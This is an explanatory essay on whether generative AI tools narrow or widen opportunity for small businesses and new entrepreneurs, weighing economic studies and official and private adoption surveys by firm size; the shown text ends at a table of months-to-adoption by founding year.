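# Do AI tools widen or narrow opportunity for small businesses and new entrepreneurs?

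## The two arguments and how to test them

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a web browser has been able to ask it for an advertisement, a first draft of a contract, a cash-flow forecast or a simple website. Large companies already had employees or consultants for that work. A café owner, or someone about to register a first business, usually did it alone, paid a lot for it or went without.

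AI tools could plausibly either narrow or widen the gap between small or new firms and their larger rivals. Newcomers and small firms may gain most because they lacked the most, which would narrow the gap. Economists call this a levelling effect. Or firms that already have staff, skill, data or money may take up the tools sooner and do more with them, which would widen the gap in a rich-get-richer pattern. In social science, that phrase goes back to the sociologist Robert K. Merton. In 1968 he used the name "Matthew effect", after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, for the way famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) describes the wider process as cumulative advantage, in which early advantages bring further ones and the gaps widen until opposing forces dampen them.

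Theory alone does not settle which argument is right. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) call AI's effect on business creation theoretically ambiguous in *AI as "Co-founder"*, a study of new firms in China. Most of the disagreement is about a few quantities that researchers can try to measure.

### Small by what measure, rich in what

Researchers define "small business" in very different ways. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025), a press release from the US government office that represents small firms, defines it as a business with fewer than 250 employees. That includes both a 200-person manufacturer with its own IT department and a bookkeeper with one assistant. Cai and colleagues instead use registered capital, with a cutoff of 1 million yuan, or roughly $140,000. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI Use by Small Businesses*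 separates employer firms, which have paid staff, from nonemployer firms, which have none.

"Rich" is an even vaguer term. It can mean having money in the bank, paid staff, skill and education, strong sales before the tool arrived (baseline performance), or a location with many engineers. These advantages often go together, but a tool can narrow the gap on one and widen it on another. Cai and colleagues report a rise in new firms after ChatGPT. The rise came from small firms and favoured first-time founders, which looks like levelling, but it was concentrated in places where inventors had already filed AI patents, which looks like a widening gap between places.

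### The levelling argument

A chatbot subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, and users give instructions in ordinary sentences, so they don't need to code or hire someone who can. Cai and colleagues emphasize this combination of a general tool and a plain-language interface. In their account, AI works like a co-founder that drafts legal documents, writes code and marketing copy, and supplies some of the managerial know-how that a first-time founder lacks. One person can then do what once took a small team with several skills. The smaller payroll reduces the need for outside investors or loans. Businesses then make sense at a smaller size, so more people can start one.

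OpenAI, which sells the tools, makes its case with simpler examples. At one of its events, a restaurant owner showed how he used ChatGPT to compare local prices and update his menus, and another owner showed how she kept track of information across a 26-event tour. These are routine office tasks that a bigger firm would hand to an employee.

Small firms may also find it easier to adopt AI. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, point to small businesses that expect a smoother transition than their larger, more rigid competitors. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on American banks, gives a formula in which a bank's cost of adopting AI has a fixed part, a part that rises with its size and a part that rises with its complexity. Complexity adds to the cost because decades of growth and acquisitions leave a bank with computer systems that do not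 fit together, a problem a sole trader with a laptop does not have.

Small and medium-sized American firms also have plenty of room to catch up with large ones. They are 47% as productive, compared with an average of 60% in other advanced economies, according to *AI Can Improve US Small Business Productivity* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. These figures do not show that AI will close the gap.

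The evidence that did most to make levelling respectable came from a customer-support operation. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses on behalf of a Fortune 500 software company. From late 2020 the company gave some agents an assistant that read each chat and suggested replies. The agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. On average they resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30%, and the weakest fifth by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in problems resolved per hour: they handled slightly more chats, but the quality of their work slipped a little. Agents with two months on the job and the tool performed as well as agents with more than six months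 and no tool. (The 2023 working paper gave 14% on average and 34% for novices, and both figures still circulate.)

The assistant came from an outside supplier, which built it on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on past support conversations, giving extra weight to those of top performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that it passed the best agents' habits to the rest, so novices received new solutions while experts received a version of what they already did. Danielle Li, one of the three researchers, told MIT Sloan that generative AI "seems to be able to decrease inequality in productivity". *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which covers a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, adds that AI can disrupt top agents' workflow.

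Newer work tests the finding outside a single workplace. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve and let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant. Without AI, the better educated outperformed the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). With AI, the difference was 0.139, about a quarter as large. An education gap remained in a follow-up exercise without the assistant, so the tool had narrowed the gap in output without closing the gap in skill.

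Less of this carries over to business owners than enthusiasts assume. Support agents work on problems that customers bring to them, and their jobs have a clear measure of success, whereas an owner has to decide which problems to work on. The agents also worked for a Fortune 500 company that already had customers, records of past conversations and a budget for training. If AI narrows the performance gap between a large firm's employees, that firm may well become a stronger competitor to small ones.

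### The widening argument

Those who expect gaps to grow argue that adopting AI takes much more than paying for a subscription. Firooz and colleagues note that firms must also reorganise production, deal with data security and train employees. Much of this work does not shrink in proportion to the firm. Learning which tasks a chatbot does well might take an owner forty hours whether sales are large or small, and a firm with staff can give the job to one person while the others carry on working.

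Companies that want their own AI systems face higher costs. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which covers the largest listed American companies, notes that firms must either bear the high fixed cost of data and model training or wait until general-purpose systems are accurate enough. It also warns of a J-curve, in which productivity falls at first, while the firm's practices lag behind its technology, and rises later. A household that lives off its business may not be able to get through the initial fall the way a company with reserves can.

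To profit from an AI tool, a firm also needs complements such as judgment, capable staff, good data or reorganised work. Economists found these decisive with earlier technologies, and they mattered in the study of customer support too, where the company's labelled conversations made the assistant good. In *How Organizations Use AI*, which draws on OpenAI's account records, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) stress that buying access is not the same as deploying the tool effectively. Among listed American companies, those with ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, were bigger and more valuable than those without it. They also spent more on research and on overheads, which economists treat as a sign of investment in know-how and organisation.

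That is weaker support for the widening argument than it looks. ChatGPT Enterprise is centrally administered, so its natural buyers are large organisations. The comparison also covers only listed companies, so it leaves out businesses such as a two-person design studio on an ordinary subscription.

Large firms may also benefit more from AI because they sell more and therefore record more data. Firooz and colleagues describe the common view that AI works better with more data. *AI Is Moving Fast—Small Businesses Can't Be Left Behind*, published by ANDE, a network that supports small businesses in developing economies, summarises a 2025 World Bank report that includes both arguments. According to the report, AI cuts the cost of market analysis, financial models and back-office work for small enterprises, while large, data-rich firms move faster, automate more efficiently and dominate digital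 markets.

### Two firms and a fixed cost

A small piece of arithmetic shows where the arguments actually part. Suppose AI saves a firm a fixed share of its revenue each year, and that learning and integrating the tool costs a fixed sum:

gain = saving rate × revenue − fixed cost

If a small firm with $100,000 in revenue and a large one with $10 million each save 2% of revenue, the small firm saves $2,000 and the large one $200,000, before subtracting the fixed cost.

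| Fixed cost | Small firm's gain | Large firm's gain | Gap in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0 (it would lose $3,000, so it does not adopt) | $195,000, or 1.95% of revenue | $195,000 |
| $500 | $1,500, or 1.5% of revenue | $199,500, or just under 2% | $198,000 |

When the fixed cost falls from $5,000 to $500, the small firm adopts the tool, and its proportional gain rises from zero to within half a percentage point of the large firm's. The dollar gap barely changes, growing by $3,000, because the large firm is a hundred times the size of the small one. Readers can therefore conclude from the same four numbers that the gap narrowed, if they compare percentages, or widened, if they compare dollars.

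The break-even revenue is the fixed cost divided by the saving rate, and it drops from $250,000 to $25,000. This illustrates the levelling argument that cheap tools make adoption worthwhile for firms that were previously too small.

But if both firms have the same saving rate and the same fixed cost, cheaper adoption can bring the small firm's proportional gain almost level with the large firm's but never above it. Dividing the whole equation by revenue gives a proportional gain equal to the saving rate minus the fixed cost as a share of revenue, and that share is always larger for the smaller firm. To gain more in proportion, the small firm needs either a higher saving rate or a lower adoption cost than the large firm. Integration costs like those in the bank paper could give it the lower adoption cost. If the large firm had to spend $100,000 on joining up its old systems, its gain would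 fall to 1% of revenue, below the small firm's 1.5%.

Firooz and colleagues model this mechanism in more detail, for a whole economy in which firms differ in productivity and using AI carries a fixed cost. Only firms above a certain productivity, which are also the larger ones, pay it. When AI gets cheaper, these firms produce more cheaply and gain market share, but some smaller firms also start using AI and win share back. The first effect is stronger until about 15% of firms use AI. After that the second is stronger, and the share of sales going to the top tenth of firms starts to fall. This share still rises and then falls when firms can improve the AI with their own data.

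About 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, so the three economists expect market concentration to fall from here. The margin is too thin for much confidence, because their calibrated model reproduces an adoption rate of 15.2%, not 18%, which places the modelled economy almost exactly on the peak. The shape of the curve seems more reliable than the country's position on it. In the model, the firms that take share from the leaders are the next most productive ones, just below the old threshold. One-person businesses would be the last to gain share, if they gained any.

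The fixed cost matters less if the saving rate, so far assumed to be the same for everybody, varies between owners. In a hypothetical case where AI is free, two owners run small shops, one with revenue of $120,000 and the other with $80,000. A chatbot gives each of them a dozen ideas. The first owner has the judgment to pick the two good ones and gains 5%, or $6,000. The second acts on a bad one and loses 1%, or $800. The gap between them grows from $40,000 to $46,800, and no discount could narrow it because the software is already free.

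But if the tool itself supplies the judgment, as the support assistant did, the weaker owner might gain 5% and the stronger one nothing, which would shrink the gap to $36,000. The effect on the gap therefore depends on whether AI supplies judgment an owner lacks or makes the judgment an owner already has more valuable. An experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs found the second pattern, with stronger businesses gaining from AI advice and weaker ones losing.

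### When every firm has the tool

Both arguments assume that a firm keeps what it saves, but competition may pass the savings on to customers. The small firm in the earlier example saves $2,000 and has a $500 fixed cost. If all its rivals make the same saving and cut their prices by 2% to win customers, the firm has to follow. It then loses $2,000 of revenue and ends up $500 worse off than before AI existed. It still adopts the tool, because without it the firm would be $2,000 worse off.

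Jay Barney, who teaches strategy at the University of Utah, argues in the university's *Don't Look to AI for a Competitive Advantage* that AI will not be a source of advantage because every firm will have to respond to it. He makes an exception for firms with an advantage that rivals cannot copy by using AI, which may find that the technology makes that advantage worth more. This exception allows the rich-get-richer pattern to return, though the "rich" could be a corporation with a famous brand or a barber whose customers have come for twenty years.

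Historically, customers have received most of the benefit of new technology. The economist William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, concluded that American producers kept only a minuscule fraction of it between 1948 and 2001. The NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* gives his figure for innovators as about 2.2%. This is an average across all nonfarm businesses over half a century, so it doesn't show which firms kept the 2.2%.

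*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) simulates AI shopping recommendations, with brands rewriting their product descriptions so that chatbots will recommend them. The first brand to do so gained 0.802 on the study's payoff scale, but when all of them did it, each gained 0.007. The fictional brands that did not rewrite their descriptions while competitors did received no recommendations in 1,414 trials. When every brand rewrote its descriptions, the established brand recovered most of its old position. The simulation is far from a real market, but as in the price war above, businesses lose out if they don't join in and gain little once everyone does.

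AI companies may take a share too. In the example, a vendor could raise its yearly price by almost $1,500 before the small firm would be better off canceling. If rivals' use of AI has already pushed market prices down, the firm has little choice but to pay. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical model of automation in a regional economy, includes a similar fixed fee. The fee lowers the profits of firms that automate and, if their owners are local, also takes spending out of the local market.

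### Five questions and two kinds of gap

Much of the public quarrel comes from people answering different questions. Five of them need separate answers.

- Who uses AI? Researchers report an adoption rate, the share of firms that use AI or have paid for it. The figure depends heavily on the wording of the survey question, or on which payments count.
- How intensively? Two firms can both count as adopters when one writes an occasional email with a chatbot and the other runs its customer service on it. Spending, the number of tasks and the volume of use all measure intensity. Chatterji and colleagues found that the output of ChatGPT Enterprise grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and that roughly half of the growth came from organisations that already had it. An adoption rate would have missed that half.
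- Who gains? Revenue, profit, hours saved and survival are all candidates, and a firm can improve on one and not on another.
- Who starts a firm? Easier entry brings in new owners, many of whom will earn little.
- Who reaches the top? *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Small firms could become as likely as large firms to use AI but fall behind in how intensively they use it. The number of founders could double while the same kinds of people still build the highly successful companies.

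Whether the gap in AI use between small and large firms is widening or narrowing can depend on how it is measured. The point gap is the difference between the two adoption rates in percentage points, and the ratio gap is one rate divided by the other. In the SBA Office of Advocacy's release, 6.3% of small firms and 11.1% of large ones used AI at the starting date, a point gap of 4.8 and a ratio of about 1.8. If the rates later reached 20% and 30%, the point gap would have more than doubled to 10 while the ratio would have fallen to 1.5, so a headline could correctly say that the divide had widened or that it had narrowed. The release says small firms are "closing the gap" because their rate rose to 8.8% within six months, but it gives no new rate for large firms, so a reader cannot calculate either gap for the later date.

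### Separating the tool from the people who choose it

Firms that adopt AI already differ from those that don't, and this selection problem makes most simple comparisons between them unreliable. Firooz and colleagues found that companies that later advertised AI jobs already had larger sales in 2010, well before generative AI. If such companies grow faster afterwards, AI may not be the cause.

The customer-support study shows how large the error can be. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats per hour, 0.8 more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never received it. But the agents who got the tool were already resolving 2.0 before they had it, which accounts for 0.3 of the difference. Some of the remaining 0.5 came from ordinary experience and from changes that affected everybody. After allowing for those, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an effect of 0.3 chats per hour, less than half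 the naive difference.

They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a new development with the change in a group affected less or not at all. If sales in affected firms rise from 10 to 16 while sales in the others rise from 8 to 11, the estimated effect is 6 minus 3, or 3. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers can only check whether the groups moved together beforehand and run tests that could overturn the result.

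Cai and colleagues divide China into small hexagonal cells and compare the number of new firms, before and after ChatGPT's release, in cells with and without earlier AI patents inside the same city. The two sets of cells followed similar paths until the release. The effect largely disappears when they sort cells by patents unrelated to AI, and it centres on zero when they assign the "AI" label at random 100 times. But the design compares places, so it can't show whether any particular founder used a chatbot, and some of the extra firms in one cell might otherwise have opened in the next.

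A randomised experiment avoids the selection problem because researchers assign the tool by lottery. The groups with and without it then differ only by chance, so a later difference in results can be attributed to the tool. If researchers record revenue and profit before the lottery, they can also test whether strong or weak businesses gained more, which is the question that divides the levelling and widening arguments. Those subgroups must be large because business income varies widely from month to month, and a few lucky owners can create a misleading pattern. The support study's pilot used a lottery, but it involved only about 50 agents, and the three economists had no records of which agents were in the control group.

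Experiments that give an AI tool to a few hundred owners but not to their rivals can't fully test the competition argument. The owners who gain may be taking customers from nearby businesses, and a lottery among scattered businesses would still show a gain. If all the competing businesses had the tool, that gain could disappear as prices fell.

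## AI use by firm size in official surveys

The US Census Bureau measures AI use through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which it sends to businesses every two weeks. In autumn 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against about 23% of firms with fewer than five. The gap is hard to track over time because the Bureau reworded its question in November 2025, and the new wording raised the figures for large firms far more than for small ones.

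### What the Census Bureau counts

The Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and contacts the groups in turn, so each business gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks. The published rates leave out businesses without paid staff, such as self-employed consultants and market traders, although much of the argument that AI levels opportunity is about such people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 20,000 businesses, one in ten of those contacted, answered each round in late 2025. The Bureau can weight the answers so that each firm size and industry counts in proportion, but weighting cannot correct for owners who skip the form because they are busy or fill it in because AI interests them.

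Since September 2023 the Bureau has asked businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to within the next six months. Because the first question covers only two weeks, an owner who drafted a business plan with a chatbot in March and didn't use it again would count as a non-user by mid-April. Respondents can also answer that they don't know, and 10 to 11% did so in late 2025.

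The Bureau originally asked about AI use "in producing goods or services". Allen explains that it chose this conservative phrasing to capture significant use. A baker who used ChatGPT only to write advertisements could honestly answer no. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions", so the same baker should now answer yes. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, points out that the national rate was about 10% under the old question in late 2025 and about 18% under the new one. Hardly any of that increase can be real growth, so a trend line that spans the change overstates the growth in AI use.

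The new wording did not raise reported AI use equally across firm sizes, so it also affects comparisons between large and small firms. The programmer Simon Willison charted the Census data by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). About 12% of the largest firms said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Their lead over the national rate grew from about 2 percentage points to about 12. Allen likewise found that the three smaller size groups had similar rates in the old series and that the link between size and adoption was stronger in the new one.

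The likely reason is that large firms do more work that doesn't directly produce goods or services. A two-person design studio spends most of its time on design, so the old question captured most of its AI use. A manufacturer with 600 employees has departments for personnel, finance, marketing and IT, and the old question missed their use of AI. Figures by industry fit this explanation. According to Allen, measured adoption rose 159% between the two series in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services, where office work is the product.

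The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026. To comply with a presidential order on terminology, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison's quotations show that the examples also changed, from machine learning and voice recognition in late 2025 to marketing, product design and customer service. Small shop owners may recognise the new examples more easily, so any jump in reported use among small firms at the end of 2026 may partly reflect the new wording.

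### The gap in 2026

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that the share of U.S. firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. The survey's wording did not change during that period. The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, 32% among those with 100 to 249, and below 20% among those with four or fewer. Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. Taken alone, those five months look like the start of a widening gap between larger and smaller firms.

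The autumn data look different at the bottom. Willison averaged the six surveys that covered mid-July to early October 2026, the last ones before the "Super Intelligence" wording:

| Employees | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

AI use among small firms had started rising again. The national rate rose from 19.8% in early May to 24.6% in early October. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the same survey by the consultant Kent Applied, provides the October figure. Firms with 50 or more employees make up 5% of American firms, so even a ten-point rise among them would have added only half a point to the national rate. Firms with fewer than 50 employees must have produced nearly all of the increase.

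AI use varies little with size among firms with fewer than 50 employees, though firms with one to four employees use it slightly more than firms with five to nineteen. The smallest firms also had relatively high use under the survey question's old wording. ITIF reported that 7% of them used AI in February 2025, the second-highest rate of any size class after the largest firms, at 11%. Allen suggests that the smallest firms' relatively high use is partly because young firms, which tend to be small, are active users of AI.

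The largest firms' lead is partly built into the measure, because a firm with more workers is more likely to have at least one who uses AI. If every worker in the country had the same 5% chance of using AI for the business in a given fortnight, about 14% of three-person firms would have at least one user, and so would almost every 250-person firm. The real gap is much smaller, presumably because the person who fills in the form at a large company does not know about, or does not count, every colleague who uses a chatbot. Still, the difference between 41% and 23% does not show how much more AI large firms use per head.

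### Were small firms closing in?

In September 2025, the SBA Office of Advocacy said small firms were closing the gap in AI use with large firms. Its figures came from the Census survey under the old wording, and showed use rising from 6.3% to 8.8% among small firms, compared with 11.1% among large firms at the start of the period. The office added that small firms might be about a year behind.

The estimate for small firms is reliable because they supply almost all of the responses, but the estimate for large firms is much less reliable. By Allen's count, firms with at least 250 employees make up 2.2% of respondents, or about 440 per survey. At that sample size, a measured rate of 12% has a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, before any allowance for weighting. The measured rate for large firms can therefore easily rise or fall by a couple of points between two surveys even if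 actual use has not changed.

The NWI Times, an Indiana newspaper, reported that AI use among large firms had slipped from 11.1% and that the Office of Advocacy acknowledged this as part of the reason for the smaller gap. If large firms had stayed at 11.1%, the gap would have shrunk from 4.8 points to 2.3, and any decline would have shrunk it further even if no more small firms used AI. In Willison's smoothed series, however, the largest firms' rate rose to about 14% in July 2025 and fell to about 12% by late August, still above 11.1%. By that measure, the final gap was about 3.2 points, so small firms had closed 1.6 points, about a third of the original difference.

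Later data do not support the claim that the gap is closing. Firms with fewer than 250 employees make up 99% of all firms, so the national rate closely approximates theirs. At the start of the new series, about 30% of the largest firms and 18% of all firms used AI, a gap of 12 points and a ratio of about 1.7. By autumn 2026 the rate for the largest firms was 40.7%, and weighting Willison's size classes by their share of firms gives about 23% for all firms. The gap had grown to almost 18 points, but use had grown at a similar proportional pace in both groups, leaving the ratio at a little under 1.8.

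The "year behind" estimate probably also understated the lag. In autumn 2026, small firms had not yet reached the 30% that large firms had reported more than eight months earlier. If small firms keep the pace of those eight months, they will need nearly another year to reach it, which would make the lag about twenty months. This projection is crude, and small firms could speed up. Still, the Office of Advocacy based its announcement on six months of data from a survey question that missed much of large firms' AI use.

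### How much the adopters do

The most detailed official evidence on how deeply firms use AI comes from extra questions about 15 business functions that the Bureau added to the survey from November 2025 to January 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function. These firms employed 32% of workers, a higher share because large employers were more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60% used it.

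Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of users, followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Two thirds used AI only to help people with their tasks, not to replace any of those tasks. AI had reduced employment at about 2% of firms.

Employees sometimes adopt AI before the firm does. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, and some firms had one kind of use without the other. The distinction is almost meaningless in a bakery with two staff, where the owner's own use is in effect the firm's use, but a company with 2,000 staff can have a lot of unofficial use that its reported use leaves out.

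Bonney and colleagues also report a positive correlation between a firm's commercial performance and how broadly it uses AI, whether they measure breadth by functions, by workers' tasks or by spending on training and new processes. This is consistent with AI widening the gap between firms, but selection could also produce it, because a company with rising sales has the cash and spare staff to try AI in more departments. Counting functions also favours larger firms, because a four-person landscaping business has no research or personnel function in which to use AI. Finding out whether adopters go on to grow faster would take studies that follow the same firms for years. Using AI in more functions was also associated with more reported cuts in employment.

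### Britain and the European Union

British official figures also show higher AI use among larger firms. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's October 2026 study, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses between January and April. AI use doubled from 16% to 32% in a year and reached 52% among larger firms, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. Only 14% of businesses called their AI tools highly or critically important. Half of adopters reported a modest overall rise in productivity, and 64% had seen no immediate effect on costs.

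Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. The gap was 21 percentage points, and the larger businesses were 1.75 times as likely to use AI, almost exactly the ratio between the largest and smallest American firms that autumn.

When the ONS asked adopters how extensively they used AI, 17% of those with fewer than ten employees said extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. Multiplied by the adoption rates, these shares mean that about 5% of all the smallest firms and about 4% of all the largest use AI extensively, so the gap between them disappears on this measure. The ONS treats these new questions as an early indication. Large companies were much more likely to be unsure of the answer, and in a three-person firm one keen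 owner can amount to extensive use. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that small firms use AI only lightly.

The most useful British evidence may be on why firms don't adopt AI. Among non-adopters in the government study, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return. The share of businesses that consider AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38% in a year. Among firms further along, 78% of those planning to adopt AI and 67% of those that already had cited limited skills, expertise or understanding of what to use it for. Fewer businesses cited cost. In the ONS survey, between 7% and 14%, depending on size, said it had prevented or delayed adoption. A cheaper subscription would do little for an owner who can't think of a use for the tool. This fits the earlier point that the time spent learning a tool can cost more than the tool itself.

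The size gap is much steeper in the European Union. In 2024, 41% of large enterprises used AI, compared with 21% of medium-sized firms and 11% of small ones, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, cited in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026). Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, so its "small" firms are bigger than the smallest American or British class, and the gap between large and very small businesses could be wider or narrower than these figures suggest. Overall AI use rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of Eurostat's results that still describes smaller firms as lagging. Denmark was at 42% and Italy at 16.4%, so a firm's country can matter about as much as its size. Calvino and Fontanelli,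 who compared eleven OECD countries in 2023, also found that larger and more digitally mature firms were ahead.

### Why other surveys find so many more users

Some private surveys report much higher numbers. Goldman Sachs reported in March 2026 that 76% of small businesses use AI. Its survey ran from 27 January to 4 February, when the Census figure for all firms was about 18%. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) reported 66%, up from 58% in 2025.

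The sample explains much of the Goldman figure. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) draws on 1,256 participants in the bank's own 10,000 Small Businesses programme, which trains owners who want to grow. People who sign up for business training are probably keener on new tools than the average small-business owner. A much smaller share of participants, 14%, had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

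Britain is an even better example, because so many organisations surveyed small firms there in 2026. The British Chambers of Commerce result below comes from IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026), and the result from Intuit, a software company, comes from Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026). Enterprise Nation, a support network for small businesses, commissioned an online survey with a sample representative by region, size and sector.

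| Survey, 2026 | Who answered | What counted as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Nation, May | 1,320 firms with fewer than 250 employees | Regular use | 21% |
| ONS, June | Businesses with fewer than 10 employees | At least one AI technology | 28% |
| British Chambers of Commerce, March | Firms, about 94% of them small or medium-sized | Active use | 54% |
| Intuit, November | Small businesses | Regular use | 88% |

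Enterprise Nation and Intuit reported "regular" AI use by small British businesses about six months apart, at 21% and 88% respectively. Real growth can't explain a 67-point difference in half a year, and wording can't explain much of it because both used the word "regular". The most likely main cause is the choice of respondents. Intuit sells accounting software with AI features, and the firms that answer its surveys may well be more digital than most. The first two rows are a better guide for a business owner who wants to know whether competitors are using AI.

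Academic economists and central banks, not only companies with something to sell, find high rates of AI use when they survey senior managers. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used AI. An Atlanta Fed survey of executives in November 2025 put the employment-weighted American rate at 78%, compared with 18% of firms in the Census survey.

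Allen thinks that most of the 60-point gap between the Atlanta Fed and Census figures comes from differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis, since the Atlanta Fed counts employees and the Census counts firms. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the rate rose from 18% to 32%. Weighting closes 14 of the 60 points, less than a quarter, so the rest must have other causes.

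Allen's other explanations look more important in that light. Census respondents may still read the question as referring to substantial use, even after the rewording. Executives may know more about their firms' AI use, or may feel pressure to report that they are modernising. Some of them probably count a pilot project or an occasional query. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Both figures can therefore be fair descriptions of the same economy, with 69% as the share of firms where somebody has tried AI and 18% as the share where it has become part of the work.

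Allen recommends the Census survey as the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI, which seems right. The case for using it to compare small and large firms is even stronger, because firms of every size answer the same question in the same two weeks. Most trade-body surveys include no large firms.

Payment records can measure AI use without questionnaires, but the results depend on whose payments they include. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses data on customers of Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and expense software.

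## Which small businesses pay for AI

Ramp's customers are companies that wanted expense software, which few corner shops do. A retail bank serves a much wider range of firms. In *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses*, Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua (2026) of the JPMorganChase Institute, the bank's research arm, searched the payments that 4.6 million small American firms made through Chase accounts from 2019 to 2025. Their records include nonemployer firms, which the Census rates omit.

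### What counts as paying

The researchers listed more than 500 AI tools. They included a provider if AI was a core part of its product or if it had invested substantially in the technology, and they counted every payment to it as a payment for AI. A firm that has ever made such a payment remains an "adopter" permanently, so a florist who bought one month of a chatbot in March 2023 and then cancelled still counts in December 2025. The adoption rate rose from 1.7% in 2019 to 17.7% in December 2025.

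This method misses free chatbots, tools a firm built for itself, AI features in other software such as accounting packages, and subscriptions that owners pay for from a personal account. It also overcounts, though by less, because a firm might pay for a listed marketing platform and never use its AI features. Marketing tools made up most of the AI purchases in the early years.

Many small businesses probably use AI without paying for it. In July 2026, 83% of about 700 owners told Chase that they used AI in their business, including features built into other software, and 44% used it daily. Yet about 16% of Chase's small businesses paid for an AI tool by business credit card that month, according to Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026). Intuit QuickBooks' *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026) shows a similar gap. Of 4.3 million American firms that use Intuit's software, 12% paid for a standalone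 AI subscription at least once between 2021 and 2025, while 77% of the American firms in its January 2026 survey reported using AI at least monthly. Company surveys tend to attract keen users, so free use can't explain the whole gap. Payment is a narrow measure, but owners are less likely to spend $20 a month on AI to look modern than to say in a survey that they use it.

Wheat and colleagues cite the Census survey, which put AI use at 17.8% in late 2025, as support for their own figure of 17.7%. The match is mostly coincidence, because their figure, unlike the Census one, includes firms without employees and counts any payment for AI since 2019. Among firms with employees in their bank data, the rate was 26.1%.

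Many adopters keep paying. The researchers call a firm a consistent user in a given year if it paid for AI in at least half the months or if its AI spending was in the top tenth. Consistent users outnumbered sporadic ones by about 1.2 to 1 in 2022 and 2023, when many firms were trying chatbots for the first time, and by nearly 1.8 to 1 in 2025. In Intuit's records, 86% of the American firms that paid for AI in 2024 paid again in 2025.

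### New firms and old ones

The study's main finding is that new firms adopt AI much faster than older ones did. Of the firms that started in 2019, 1.2% were paying for AI at the outset, compared with 6.5% of those that started in 2025. The 2019 group took 77 months to reach 10% adoption, while the 2025 group took about six.

That comparison is less impressive with dates attached. If a typical firm opened in the middle of its year, each group reached 10% at about the following time:

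| Year the firms started | Months to reach 10% | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77 | December 2025 |
| 2020 | 62 | September 2025 |
| 2021 | 51 | October 2025 |
| 2022 | 37 | August 2025 |
| 2023 | 23 | June 2025 |
| 2024 | 15 | October 2025 |
| 2025 | 6 | January 2026 |

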